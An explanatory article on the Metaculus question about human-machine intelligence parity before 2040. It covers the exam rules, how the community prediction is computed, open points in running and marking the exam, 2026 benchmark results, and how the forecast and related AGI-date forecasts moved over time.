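# The Metaculus question on human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 and its forecast history

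## What the question asks and how Metaculus produces its number

Metaculus is a website where anyone can give a probability for a future event, and it combines the answers into one figure. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched it in 2015. On 1 December 2016 the site opened question 384, "Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?" (the parity question). The question is narrower than its title suggests. It is about whether a machine will outscore at least two of three graduate students who take the same two-hour exam (the parity exam). The community prediction is the site's combined forecast of the probability that a machine will pass the exam before 2040.

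*Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016) lists its author only as "Anthony". This is almost certainly Anthony Aguirre, who has spoken publicly about "when we started to put AI prediction questions on Metaculus".

### What Aguirre wanted from such questions

Aguirre explained why he started the site in *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (2016), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He complained that some experts, when asked about a catastrophe that could end humanity, say only that it isn't very likely, even when offered 0.0001%, 1% and 10% to choose from. That answer is too vague to help anyone divide money or effort between nuclear war, engineered viruses and superintelligent AI. Aguirre wanted a "probability map" of possible futures instead. He thought it would take many contributors,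 a way to find the people who forecast well, and a system to combine and calibrate their forecasts. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site is named after the Mentaculus, a fictional probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

Aguirre was more exact about questions in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Art of Predicting with Anthony Aguirre and Andrew Critch* (31 July 2017), released eight months after the parity question opened. In a general discussion of forecasting with Critch, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, he named four marks of a good prediction. It should be specific enough that everyone later agrees on whether the event happened, and it should be stated as a probability. It should also be precise, by which he meant close to 0% or 100%, and well calibrated, so that if someone gives 90% to each of 100 events, about 90 of them occur.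 Precision and calibration can conflict, because someone who answers 50% to everything runs little risk of being badly wrong but gives no useful information.

Critch objected that calibration is a property of a forecaster, not of a single forecast. This matters for the parity question because it will resolve only once. If the crowd's forecast is 96% and the answer is No, that miss alone can't prove that the crowd was badly calibrated, because events given a 96% chance should fail to happen one time in 25.

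The parity question looks odd because it has to be specific. If it asked only whether machines will be as intelligent as people, people could argue in 2040 about what intelligence is. Using an exam with a score mostly avoids that argument. Aguirre warned, however, that specificity is "surprisingly difficult", because unforeseen circumstances can make a question's answer unclear.

On Metaculus he had seen people who knew a tremendous amount about a subject but were terrible at making predictions about it. He gave himself as an example. He knows a lot about black holes, but he expected that someone who knew nothing about them and had tracked how citations grow would beat him at guessing how many citations a black-hole paper would get. He was therefore very skeptical of expert surveys about the future, and hoped to combine subject knowledge with proven forecasting skill.

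He also worried about accurate forecasts. He said that if Metaculus ever convinced him that superintelligence was very probably less than ten years away, he would want to think through how governments and companies might react before "shouting that information from the rooftops".

### The rules of the exam

Forecasting on the parity question closes on 1 January 2035, and the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2040. Nobody can change a forecast between those dates, but a pass still counts. Metaculus interprets "before" a date as before its first moment in UTC, so a pass must occur by the end of 2039 UTC. An earlier pass would end the question early.

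The resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a question ends as Yes or No. A commenter under *Taboo human-level intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted them for the parity question. In order, they are:

1. Three expert interviewers set the exam.
2. Four candidates sit it: one machine system and three humans. The humans are graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, from universities in the top 25 for research on some recognised list. The interviewers have no part in choosing them.
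3. Over two hours the interviewers put an identical series of questions to all four, electronically, by text, image, speech or other means. The interviewers pick the questions, and their aim is to favour the humans.
4. All four have full access to the internet. None may consult another person, and the students can't reach the competing machine online.
5. A disinterested third party scores the exam blind, without knowing which answers came from the machine.
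6. The answer is Yes if the machine "outscores at least two of the three humans" on such a test before 2040.

Manifold's prediction market *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* copies the first five rules word for word but omits the sixth, so the pass condition is worth checking against the live Metaculus page before using it to settle a dispute. The market's price is not a substitute for the Metaculus forecast, because the market has a deadline ten years earlier and adds a ban on consulting other AI systems. If nobody runs the exam, the market also resolves to its author's own estimate of whether an existing system could pass.

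The sixth rule amounts to requiring the machine to beat the middle of the three human scores. If the students get 80, 65 and 50 points, the machine needs more than 65. Everyone answers the same questions, so the machine doesn't compete with each student only in that student's own field. If the interviewers ask about all three subjects, the physicist has to answer computer science questions and the mathematician has to answer physics questions, which helps a candidate who is good at all three.

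The test is also "parity" in a literal sense. If the machine performed exactly like a fourth student from the same pool, it would have a one-half chance of coming first or second out of four, leaving ties aside. The instruction to favour the humans makes passing harder, by an amount that depends on how good the interviewers are at finding things machines do badly. The commenter who quoted the rules, a physics graduate of a top-25 university, called the test "a pretty high bar" and was not at all confident of passing.

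The requirement that the machine be inaccessible online stops the students from forwarding the questions to it. The wording leaves several gaps, including whether the students may use a different AI system.

### From single forecasts to the community prediction

A forecaster on Metaculus moves a slider to a probability and can revise it until the question closes. Forecasters don't buy shares or stake money, so Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the company is not a prediction market. They earn scores for accuracy and sometimes win cash prizes in tournaments. By default, the site leaves bots' forecasts out of the combined figure.

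That figure is a median weighted toward recent forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. The *n*th forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, so the weights rise gradually. The community prediction is the value that splits the total weight in half.

Five invented forecasters are enough to see how much the choice of average matters:

| Forecaster, oldest first | Forecast | Weight |
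|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 90% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 92% | 5.7 |
| 4 | 95% | 7.4 |
| 5 | 96% | 9.4 |

The mean of the five forecasts is 76.6%, because the one sceptic lowers it. The plain median, the middle value, is 92%. The weighted median is the forecast at which the weights, added up from the lowest forecast, reach half their total, which is 14.6. The first three forecasts have a combined weight of 12.5 and the fourth brings the sum to 19.9, so the weighted median is the fourth forecast, 95%. If the sceptic had said 1% instead of 10%, the mean would have dropped to 74.8% and neither median would have changed.

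Because newer forecasts carry more weight, the weighted median can fall when a forecaster becomes more confident of a Yes. Suppose the sceptic raises their forecast from 10% to 50% and nobody else changes theirs. The sceptic's forecast is now the newest and carries the most weight, so the median falls from 95% to 92%. One such update hardly matters among thousands of forecasters, but a small rise or fall in the graph is not a reliable guide to what they have learned.

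Around September 2024, with 1,386 forecasters, the median on Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* was 97.5% and the mean was 83.2%. Those are odds of 39 to 1 and about 5 to 1 in favor of Yes. A minority of forecasters must have been far more doubtful than the median suggests. The median is still a reasonable headline figure because a few careless or mischievous entries barely move it, but it doesn't show how strongly the minority disagrees.

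Metaculus's rule of thumb is that on a question with *N* forecasters, roughly √N of them have to enter or update a forecast before the community prediction changes substantially. The parity question had about 2,800 forecasters in November 2025, so the threshold was about 53 people.

Some of those 2,800 may no longer count. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast that has gone 10% of the question's lifetime without an update. For the parity question, that is a little under 22 months if the lifetime runs from opening to close. Withdrawals can shift the figure even when nobody changes their forecast. In Metaculus' example, three forecasters at 80%, 60% and 20% have a median of 60%. When the one at 60% withdraws, the median drops to 50%.

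The description of the method has changed over time, so Metaculus may not have calculated its early figures in quite the same way as its recent ones. In the 2017 podcast, Aguirre told Critch that visitors to an open question saw "just the median". The site also ran a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and corrected for overconfidence. According to Aguirre, events that forecasters put at 95% typically happened about 80% of the time. The site hid this aggregate until a question closed so that people wouldn't move their forecasts toward it.

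Metaculus retired the second aggregate in November 2024, and the loss looks small. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the community prediction. The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.

### Turing tests and the two AGI questions

The parity exam grades a machine on its answers, not on how well it imitates a person, though readers often take it for a Turing test. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. A machine could answer the parity exam in a style no human would ever use and still get full marks. The scoring is blind only to keep the marker fair.

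A system could pass either test and fail the other. One that solved a hard problem in a second would reveal itself as a machine to a Turing judge unless it pretended to be slower, and a fluent talker could fool the judges but fail at graduate mathematics. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) covers a well-known Turing test wager between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and its page links to the parity question as a different one.

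People also often confuse the parity question with two Metaculus questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Definitions of AGI vary, including between these two questions. Both ask for a date, whereas the parity question asks for a probability.

The easier of the two, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, also by "Anthony", opened on 18 January 2020. Its criteria include a Turing test at the level of the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots. The system must also reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

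The harder one drops "weakly" from the title. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces much of its text, under which one unified system has to meet every criterion. Among them are:

- a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio files
- the assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware
- at least 90% average accuracy across a large question-and-answer dataset by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues

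This question can also resolve without a full demonstration. According to the copy in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a credible statement from the developers is enough, as is a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The parity question's rules include no such alternatives.

The parity question is easily confused with the harder AGI question because both involve a two-hour test in which human questioners try to make things difficult for the machine. In the AGI question's Turing test, the judges try to identify the machine, while the interviewers in the parity exam look for questions on which the students will outscore it. The AGI question also includes a task involving a model car, which the parity exam does not.

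Forecasters treat the events as different. In late 2025 the parity question stood at 96%. The harder AGI question had a median date of June 2033, and Anthony's page showed a range extending to June 2045. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, as ranges on the site's graphs do, forecasters put at least a 25% chance on AGI not arriving before 2040, compared with a 4% chance of parity not arriving by then. Quoting the 96% as Metaculus' chance of AGI before 2040 would therefore understate the forecasters' doubt by a factor of six or more.

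## Running the exam and judging a pass

One sitting of the parity exam would take an afternoon and about eight people, including the organiser and the marker. Money is not much of an obstacle. The organiser would have more difficulty settling the many points that the resolution criteria leave open, several of which could decide whether the machine passes.

### Choosing the people and the machine

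The interviewers must be experts, but the rules don't specify their fields or who appoints them. The obvious panel would be three professors, one from each of the students' fields, though an organiser who took the instruction to favour the humans seriously would want at least one member whose job is finding mistakes in AI systems. A physicist who has hardly used such systems will probably set hard physics questions, which by 2026 were about the worst way to help the students.

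The students could vary a great deal, since "graduate student" covers both someone in the first term of a master's degree and someone about to defend a doctorate. There are also no rules on pay or preparation, and a student competing for a large prize would presumably try harder than one offered little or nothing. An organiser who wanted a pass could recruit weak students from excellent universities without breaking any rule. The machine only has to beat two of the three students, so one brilliant student can't prevent a pass.

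If the panel asks for a lot of working code, the result might depend on which company's system takes the exam. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score so far, 170, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The criteria refer to a "machine system", which probably allows a combination of several models, with software that sends each question to the best one.

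Read literally, the condition that the machine must not be reachable over the internet would rule out every model on public sale. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company planned to offer the model to all paying ChatGPT users and to outside developers within days of its launch. The sensible reading is that the organiser blocks the students' access to the competing machine for two hours, but someone could use the literal wording to dispute a pass.

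### Setting the questions

The criteria don't limit the questions to physics, mathematics and computer science. The choice of students suggests an academic exam, but the phrase "generalized intelligence test" in the criteria suggests something broader. The rules as written would allow a panel to ask only about quantum field theory, or to ask the candidates to count the coffee mugs in a photograph.

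It also matters whether the panel fixes its questions in advance. Jacob Pfau's version on Manifold explicitly lets the experts invent new exam questions as they go. The Metaculus criteria require an identical series of questions for all four candidates, which rules out private follow-ups but leaves room for improvising. If the interviewers read the answers as they arrive and notice after an hour that one candidate keeps misreading diagrams, they could spend the second hour on diagrams, as long as everyone gets the same ones. The interviewers may know from the start which candidate is the machine, since only the marker has to work blind. This would make the exam much harder for the machine than one with questions fixed in advance.

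The two-hour limit can help either side, depending on the questions. Two hundred short technical questions would suit the machine, because the students would run out of time, while the students would do better with thirty questions that a person can answer at a glance.

### Policing the internet

When the parity question opened in 2016, full access to the internet mostly meant access to pages that people had written. A student can now use a chatbot, and even an ordinary search may return an answer written by an AI system. The criteria forbid either one only if the system behind it is the competing machine.

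If the organiser allows students to use AI assistants, each student may have one that is nearly as good as the machine, and can correct it where the student knows better. The machine might then lose to all three students, but the exam would be comparing it with people using AI rather than with unaided people. The same wording would also let the machine consult other AI systems.

Pfau's ban on consulting other AI systems closes this gap. Candidates may still use services that rely on AI internally, such as Google's search results, but the administrator should do their best to remove direct AI content, such as the generated answers above some search results. An organiser could apply the same ban to the Metaculus exam by giving the students supervised computers with filtered search pages and recording their screens. A critic could object that the students would then not have full access.

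Internet access would be less of a problem if the interviewers used new questions, since questions copied from a textbook would mostly test how fast someone can search. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an earlier round of testing on very difficult mathematics problems, defends letting models search the web on the grounds that the problems are not public and looking up papers is legitimate.

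### Marking the scripts

Blind marking is hard to achieve because a machine's answers may be longer and tidier than a student's, and they may arrive within seconds. A student in a hurry drops symbols and leaves sentences unfinished. The organiser could ask for short final answers, have someone retype all four scripts in one format, and hide the times. Several markers could then guess which script came from the machine. Random guesses would be right a quarter of the time. A much higher rate would mean that the blinding had failed, and there is no rule on what to do in that case.

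The answer key can be wrong too. Sous (2026), in *Is Physics Dead?*, describes how physicists at Yale and elsewhere audited well-known physics benchmarks on which the best models appeared to be weak. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from before GPT-6 Astra, had scored only 32% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems, and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (The News International, 2026) reports that of 250 answers marked wrong, 12 were genuine physics errors by the model. Most were marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions, incorrect reference answers or bad grading. After the tests were corrected, leading models' scores rose from as low as 30% to as high as 94%.

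Three interviewers writing an answer key for a one-afternoon exam would probably make mistakes too. If the machine answers more questions correctly than the students, those mistakes would lower its score more than theirs, because more of its correct answers could be marked wrong. The marker therefore needs to know three or more subjects well enough to overrule the key.

The largest gap is how to combine the marks. In the invented results below, each student is strong in one subject and the machine is good at everything. The last two columns add a set of puzzles, worth half of the final mark, that the interviewers chose because machines do badly on them.

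| Candidate | Physics | Mathematics | Computer science | Total of the three | Puzzles | Final mark with puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics student | 85 | 50 | 30 | 165 | 95 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics student | 45 | 85 | 40 | 170 | 95 | 75.8 |
| Computer science student | 30 | 45 | 85 | 160 | 95 | 74.2 |
| Machine | 80 | 80 | 80 | 240 | 60 | 70.0 |

Without the puzzles, the machine wins easily on totals but loses to the specialist in every subject, 80 to 85. Someone who thinks parity means matching a physicist at physics would say it failed in all three subjects. Under the criteria, the machine must outscore two humans "on such a test", and since everyone takes the same test, the total is the more natural measure. But no rule requires the marker to add up the marks or weight the subjects equally.

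With the puzzles, the same machine comes last. The result depends on the puzzles' share of the total marks, *w*. The machine's mark is 80 − 20*w* and the middle student's is 55 + 40*w*, so they tie when *w* is 25/60, or about 42%. The machine passes at 40% and fails at 45%. An organiser who sets the weights after seeing the scripts could decide whether the machine passes, so the weights have to be public before the exam begins.

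### Whether a 2026 system would pass

On the academic questions, the machine is now stronger than the invented scores in the 80s suggest. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by the QbitAI writer henry (2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no model had solved. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, the revised Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public, and the main scores count only the private ones. A score of 97.6% is therefore 40 problems out of 41. About a year earlier, Epoch AI recorded GPT-5 Pro solving six of the original 48 problems (13%) in one run.

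FrontierMath is an imperfect guide to the exam because OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions at the time of the GPT-5 Pro runs. If the interviewers write new questions, there would be no doubt about whether the developer had seen them beforehand.

*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the summary of TheoPhysEval, a test of this kind with 50 unpublished, research-level problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. GPT-6 Astra, working without human hints, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It could search the literature and write scripts for calculations, much as the parity exam's internet rule would allow. A graduate student with two hours for the whole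 exam would be unlikely to finish even one of these problems.

The evidence for computer science is less direct, since Lee's figures are about software engineering, but neither leading system looks weak there. Sous still sees serious faults in how current models handle a research project: they drift, forget earlier results and often fail to find the next useful step. These faults show up over a week of work, so a two-hour exam of separate questions would mostly miss them.

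The students' best chance of beating the machine is on questions with pictures. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many mugs in the foreground of a photograph have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped the models much less with visual perception than with text.

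Overall, the five best models still got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. That drop matters a great deal to anyone who relies on a model every day, but the single-try score is the better guide for the parity exam, because a candidate normally answers each question once. Even if the machine scored only 86 on the puzzles in the table, its final mark would be 83, which is a pass.

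A clever panel would look for harder tests, such as *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions on seven kinds of visual perception, ranging from reading text in images to tracking objects. It includes only questions that ordinary people answer reliably and that a model can't answer from text or background knowledge alone. The models tested on it showed consistent weaknesses. Interviewers would do better to write new questions of the same type, since a candidate might already know the published ones.

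Unfamiliar puzzle games are another candidate. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), Greg Kamradt reported that the model scored 62.7% on a set of such games, close to the invented 60 in the table. Later models have scored higher. The score also depends on the setup. ARC Prize used its standard one, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects, while OpenAI reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for the same model. Whoever enters the machine for the parity exam would presumably choose the most favourable setup.

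Suppose the machine gets 97 on the academic questions and 62.7 on the puzzles, with half the marks for each. Its final mark is about 80, which beats all three students in the table. Interviewers who want the students to win can still set academic questions that everybody can answer, so that the puzzle scores determine the result. If the students average 90 on these questions and again get 95 on the puzzles, they finish at 92.5. The machine then needs more than 85 on the puzzles to beat them, even with a perfect academic score. Difficult academic questions would widen the machine's lead.

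The best 2026 systems would very probably pass an exam that three professors set in their own subjects, but they could well fail one set by a panel that had spent months collecting their visual mistakes. A failure doesn't end the Metaculus question, and there is no limit on attempts. A machine with a 20% chance of passing each time would have an 89% chance of at least one pass in ten independent sittings. The criteria don't forbid a company from holding all ten in private and announcing only the one its system passed.

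### If nobody holds the exam

No one appears to have run the exam so far. A recognised pass would have closed Anthony's question, but it was still open in November 2025, nine years after its launch.

Researchers have compared machines with students in simpler ways. UCLA's *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Taylor Webb and his colleagues gave the same visual reasoning puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-3 and 40 undergraduates. GPT-3 solved 80% of them, and the students averaged just below 60%. The model couldn't process images, so the researchers converted the shapes to text. In the parity exam, that conversion would raise a dispute about whether the candidates had received identical questions. The experiment also had no panel trying to make the machine lose.

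If nobody holds the exam before 2040, the wording supports two different outcomes. The question could resolve No, because the machine has to outscore two humans on a test and would not have done so. But the criteria open by asking forecasters to "assume" that someone will hold the exam before 2040. If that assumption turns out false, the question has no clear answer, and an ambiguous resolution would be more appropriate.

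Metaculus has faced a similar problem on a smaller scale. *If tested, would GPT-3 demonstrate text-based intelligence parity with human 4th graders?* drew 93 forecasters, who put the chance at 26%. *If tested, would the most powerful question-answering AI system as of 2022-06-01* (2020) was the same question about fifth graders, and the community prediction from 54 forecasters was 19%. Both questions resolved as ambiguous, probably because nobody ran the tests. Comparing a chatbot with some ten-year-olds is far easier to arrange than the parity exam, so a large community's interest in a question doesn't mean that anyone will do the experiment.

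Metaculus can also annul a question, as it did with one that asked when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts. The crowd's estimate at the time was August 2032.

If no one runs the exam, Pfau will resolve his market to his own probability estimate. If he settles on 80%, a Yes share pays 80% of its full value. If someone tests a state-of-the-art system in 2029 and it fails, the market resolves to No. Pfau has promised not to trade in the market.

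This guarantees an answer, but traders are then partly forecasting Pfau's opinion. He defined the same method more precisely in another market, *Will an AI system out-perform the Metaculus community prediction before 2026?*, where his credence was to cover what an existing model could do after one engineer had spent four months adapting it. The parity market has no such allowance, so a system that fails as sold but would pass after a few months of training on diagrams could count either way, depending on what Pfau takes "an existing AI system" to mean.

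## Reading the forecast from 2016 to 2026

The oldest dated value for the parity question is from mid-April 2021, more than four years after the question opened. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gave it as 54% in a short list of other people's estimates of when advanced AI might arrive. By autumn 2024 the community prediction was 97.5%, and on three dates in late 2025 it was 96%.

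| Date | Community prediction | Odds of Yes | Forecasters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 to March 2021 | no dated value | | | |
| Mid-April 2021 | 54% | 1.17 to 1 | not recorded | Carlsmith |
| May 2021 to August 2024 | no dated value | | | |
| September or October 2024 | 97.5% | 39 to 1 | 1,386 | Anthony |
| November 2024 to August 2025 | no dated value | | | |
| 19 September 2025 | 96% | 24 to 1 | about 2,700 | Metaculus |
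| 30 October 2025 | 96% | 24 to 1 | about 2,700 | Metaculus |
| 21 November 2025 | 96% | 24 to 1 | about 2,800 | Anthony |
| December 2025 to December 2026 | no dated value | | | |

The gaps cover the launch of GPT-3, all of 2022 and 2023, and the past year. Anyone with access to the live question page could fill them in from Metaculus's graph of the full history. Without that data, a straight line from 54% to 97.5% would be a guess.

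The question was still open on 21 November 2025, but its status in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Manifold's market on the same exam, with a 2030 deadline, was still trading in May 2026, at 74% with 32 traders. A recognised pass would have ended that market, so this is indirect evidence that there had been none by then.

### Why odds are the better scale

The forecast rose by 43.5 percentage points, which multiplied the odds by 33. It then fell by 1.5 points, which looks negligible but cut the odds by more than a third. The same 1.5-point drop from 54% would have cut the odds by only 6%.

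Odds suit this purpose because evidence multiplies them. Suppose a piece of news is three times as likely if a machine will pass the exam as it is if no machine will. A forecaster who hears it should triple their odds, whatever they were before. Someone at 54% goes to 78%, and someone at 97.5% goes to 99.2%. The news is equally strong evidence in both cases, although it moves the first forecaster by 24 points and the second by less than two.

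The odds rose 33-fold over the 42 months from mid-April 2021 to October 2024. That is an average of about 1.18-fold every two months, since the 21st root of 33 is 1.18. The average doesn't show when the rise happened, and the odds could have barely moved for two years and then shot up.

Rounding a probability near 100% can change the odds a lot. In 2024, Anthony's page showed a headline figure of 98% above the more exact 97.5%, and using the headline gives odds of 49 to 1 instead of 39 to 1. If the 96% from 2025 is also rounded, the true odds that year were between 21 and 28 to 1, still clearly lower than in 2024.

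### The effects of GPT-3 and GPT-4

The parity question's record gives little support to the common account that OpenAI's GPT-3 (mid-2020) and GPT-4 (March 2023) drove the rise, mostly because the record is so sparse.

GPT-3 had been out for almost eleven months when the forecast stood at 54%. Its effect on the forecast is unknown without an earlier value, but most of the climb probably came after that point. If GPT-3 had raised the odds as much as the 33-fold increase that followed, the forecast would have started at about 3.4%. That seems too low, because in early 2020 forecasters on the easier AGI date question had a median of 2050, only ten years after the parity question's deadline.

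GPT-4 came out during the longest gap between recorded forecasts since 2021. The previous recorded forecast was 54%, 23 months before the release, and the next was 97.5%, about a year and a half after it. The forecast on the day before the release is unknown and could have been 60% or 95%.

The two AGI date questions have a fuller record. Carlsmith gave a median of 2038, almost certainly for the easier one. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article published between March and July 2023, compares both medians with those from about a year earlier. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which analyses a forecasting tournament, lists both medians for 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

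| When forecasters gave it | Median, easier AGI question | Median, harder AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| Late 2020 | about 2032 | |
| Mid-April 2021 | 2038 | |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | |
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Between March and July 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| November 2025 | | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
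| Between late July and late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

GPT-3 may well have helped move the median on the easier question 18 years closer during 2020, although the question had only about 20 forecasters at the start. By October 2021 the median was back to about 2047. Either forecasters had second thoughts about GPT-3 or different people were forecasting.

The parity question has no dated value from late 2020 or late 2021. If its forecast followed the same path as the other question's, it was above 54% in late 2020 and below that in late 2021. The two forecasts agreed in April 2021, when the other question's median was 2038 and the odds of parity by 2040 were slightly better than even, but a single match is weak evidence that they moved together.

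GPT-4 came too late to explain most of the shift on the easier question. The median for that question moved about 17 years closer between spring 2022 and spring or summer 2023, and at least 14 of those years came before ChatGPT or GPT-4 was available. The median for the harder question moved about 26 years closer in total, including 17 years before the end of October 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could account for the other eight or nine.

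The Decoder said recent advances, "especially in language models", were "probably" responsible. The dates fit that explanation, because language models were improving throughout 2022. Google released PaLM, a language model much larger than GPT-3, in early April, and within a few weeks the median on the easier question fell from about 2043 to 2036. People who followed the question at the time pointed to papers like PaLM's, but they also noticed that many new forecasters had just arrived, which could be a different explanation for the drop.

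After 2023, the easier question's median moved later almost as fast as time passed. In 2023, forecasters expected the system in January 2026, and in June 2026 they expected it in June 2028. Then the dates moved closer again. Within about four months at most, the harder question's median moved from February 2033 to November 2030, and the upper end of its range moved from June 2041 to October 2036. If that range covers the middle half of the probability, forecasters now see a less than 25% chance that the AGI described in the harder question will not arrive before 2040. The parity forecast may well have risen since November 2025 too, but there is no basis for giving a specific figure.

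### Newcomers, stale forecasts and dissenters

The number of forecasters on the parity question is a poor guide to how many opinions the 96% reflects. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest 50 or so out of 1,386 carry half the total weight. With 2,800 forecasts, the newest 72 or so carry half. A link in a popular newsletter could bring in that many forecasters in a day.

Something like this may have happened to the easier AGI question in spring 2022, when the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 in about a month. If Metaculus used the same weights there and none of the earlier forecasters updated, the 70 newcomers would have had about seven-eighths of the weight and could have moved the median by years on their own. They may have been well informed and reacting sensibly to new papers, or they may have been caught up in a panic.

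The number of forecasters on the parity question nearly doubled between autumn 2024 and September 2025, from 1,386 to about 2,700. Comments grew much less, from 147 to 188 by November, so part of the increase could come from a change in how the site counts forecasters. If the increase was real, the new forecasters alone could account for the forecast's drop from 97.5% to 96%.

Metaculus weights forecasts by their order, not their age. If nobody updates a question for six months, its newest forecasts keep full weight unless the site withdraws them. Three readings of 96% in about nine weeks could therefore mean that opinion was steady or that few people were paying attention.

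The gap between the median and the mean in 2024 gives a rough measure of dissent. If Metaculus calculated both from the same forecasts with the same weights, half of the weight was on forecasts of 97.5% or more. To bring the mean down to 83.2%, the other half had to average at most about 69%. Several mixtures would do this:

- 15% of forecasters at 1% and everyone else at 97.5%
- 30% of forecasters at 50% and everyone else at 97.5%

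In the first case, a small group thinks a pass is almost impossible, while in the second, nearly a third of the crowd has no strong view. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two published figures, but they could from the histogram on the question's page.

A dissenter could expect machines to be easily good enough and still give a low number because they doubt that anyone will hold the exam. Others may have given 50% in 2019 and never updated their forecasts. If the mean counts old forecasts equally while the median favours new ones, those old forecasts would lower the mean and hardly affect the median, and some of the apparent disagreement would reflect only old opinions.

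### Question 1394: will the odds triple in two months?

Another Metaculus question concerns how fast the parity forecast will move. In *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* (question 1394), Tamay asked whether the parity odds would at least triple within any two-month period before the close date. Manifold's *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* reproduces the question's text. Tamay's question was meant to detect discontinuous progress, meaning a single advance that puts AI well above its previous trend. If progress comes in a few big jumps, its past pace is a bad guide to the future, and one team could get far ahead of the others.

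The examples in the text are a rise from 60% to at least 81.8%, from 70% to 87.5%, from 80% to 92.3%, or from 90% to 96.4%, each of which triples the odds. From 96%, the forecast would have to reach 98.6% for the odds to triple, and a reader who watched only the percentages would probably miss that change.

The odds rose 33-fold after April 2021, slightly more than three triplings (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). If the rise was even, the odds grew 1.18-fold every two months, far below the threefold threshold. But if they tripled in one of the 21 two-month periods, they needed to grow by an average of only 1.13-fold in each of the other 20. The dated values are consistent with both histories, so only the site's full record can show whether the odds tripled within two months during those years.

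In autumn 2024, Tamay's question was still unresolved, with a median forecast of 80% and a mean of 76.8% from 526 forecasters. If it had been common knowledge that the odds had already tripled, those figures should have been close to 100%. In September 2025, the Manifold market, which resolves the same way as the Metaculus question, was still open at 77%, though with only 14 traders.

The sharp jump given an 80% chance could happen without a dramatic breakthrough. If a company announced that its system had passed the exam, the parity forecast would probably go above 99% within days, and the odds would triple even if the system was only slightly better than last year's. A recovery from a dip would also count. If pessimistic forecasters pushed the community prediction from 97.5% down to 90% and it returned to 97.5% within two months, the odds would rise from 9 to 39, more than fourfold, without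 any progress in AI.

The rules also have a flaw that Tamay could hardly have foreseen. They require the odds to triple in both the community prediction and the Metaculus Prediction, a second aggregate that the site retired in November 2024. If the retired aggregate no longer updates, a later jump can't meet the condition as written. The site's administrators could decide to use the community prediction alone, or they could annul the question, which Metaculus does when the facts are clear but a key assumption of the question has failed.

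## Using the forecast in an argument

Carlsmith cited the 54% figure in April 2021, but his argument depended little on it. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and was estimating the risk that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The first of his six premises is that by then it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the effects of gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. He gave this premise a probability of about 65%.

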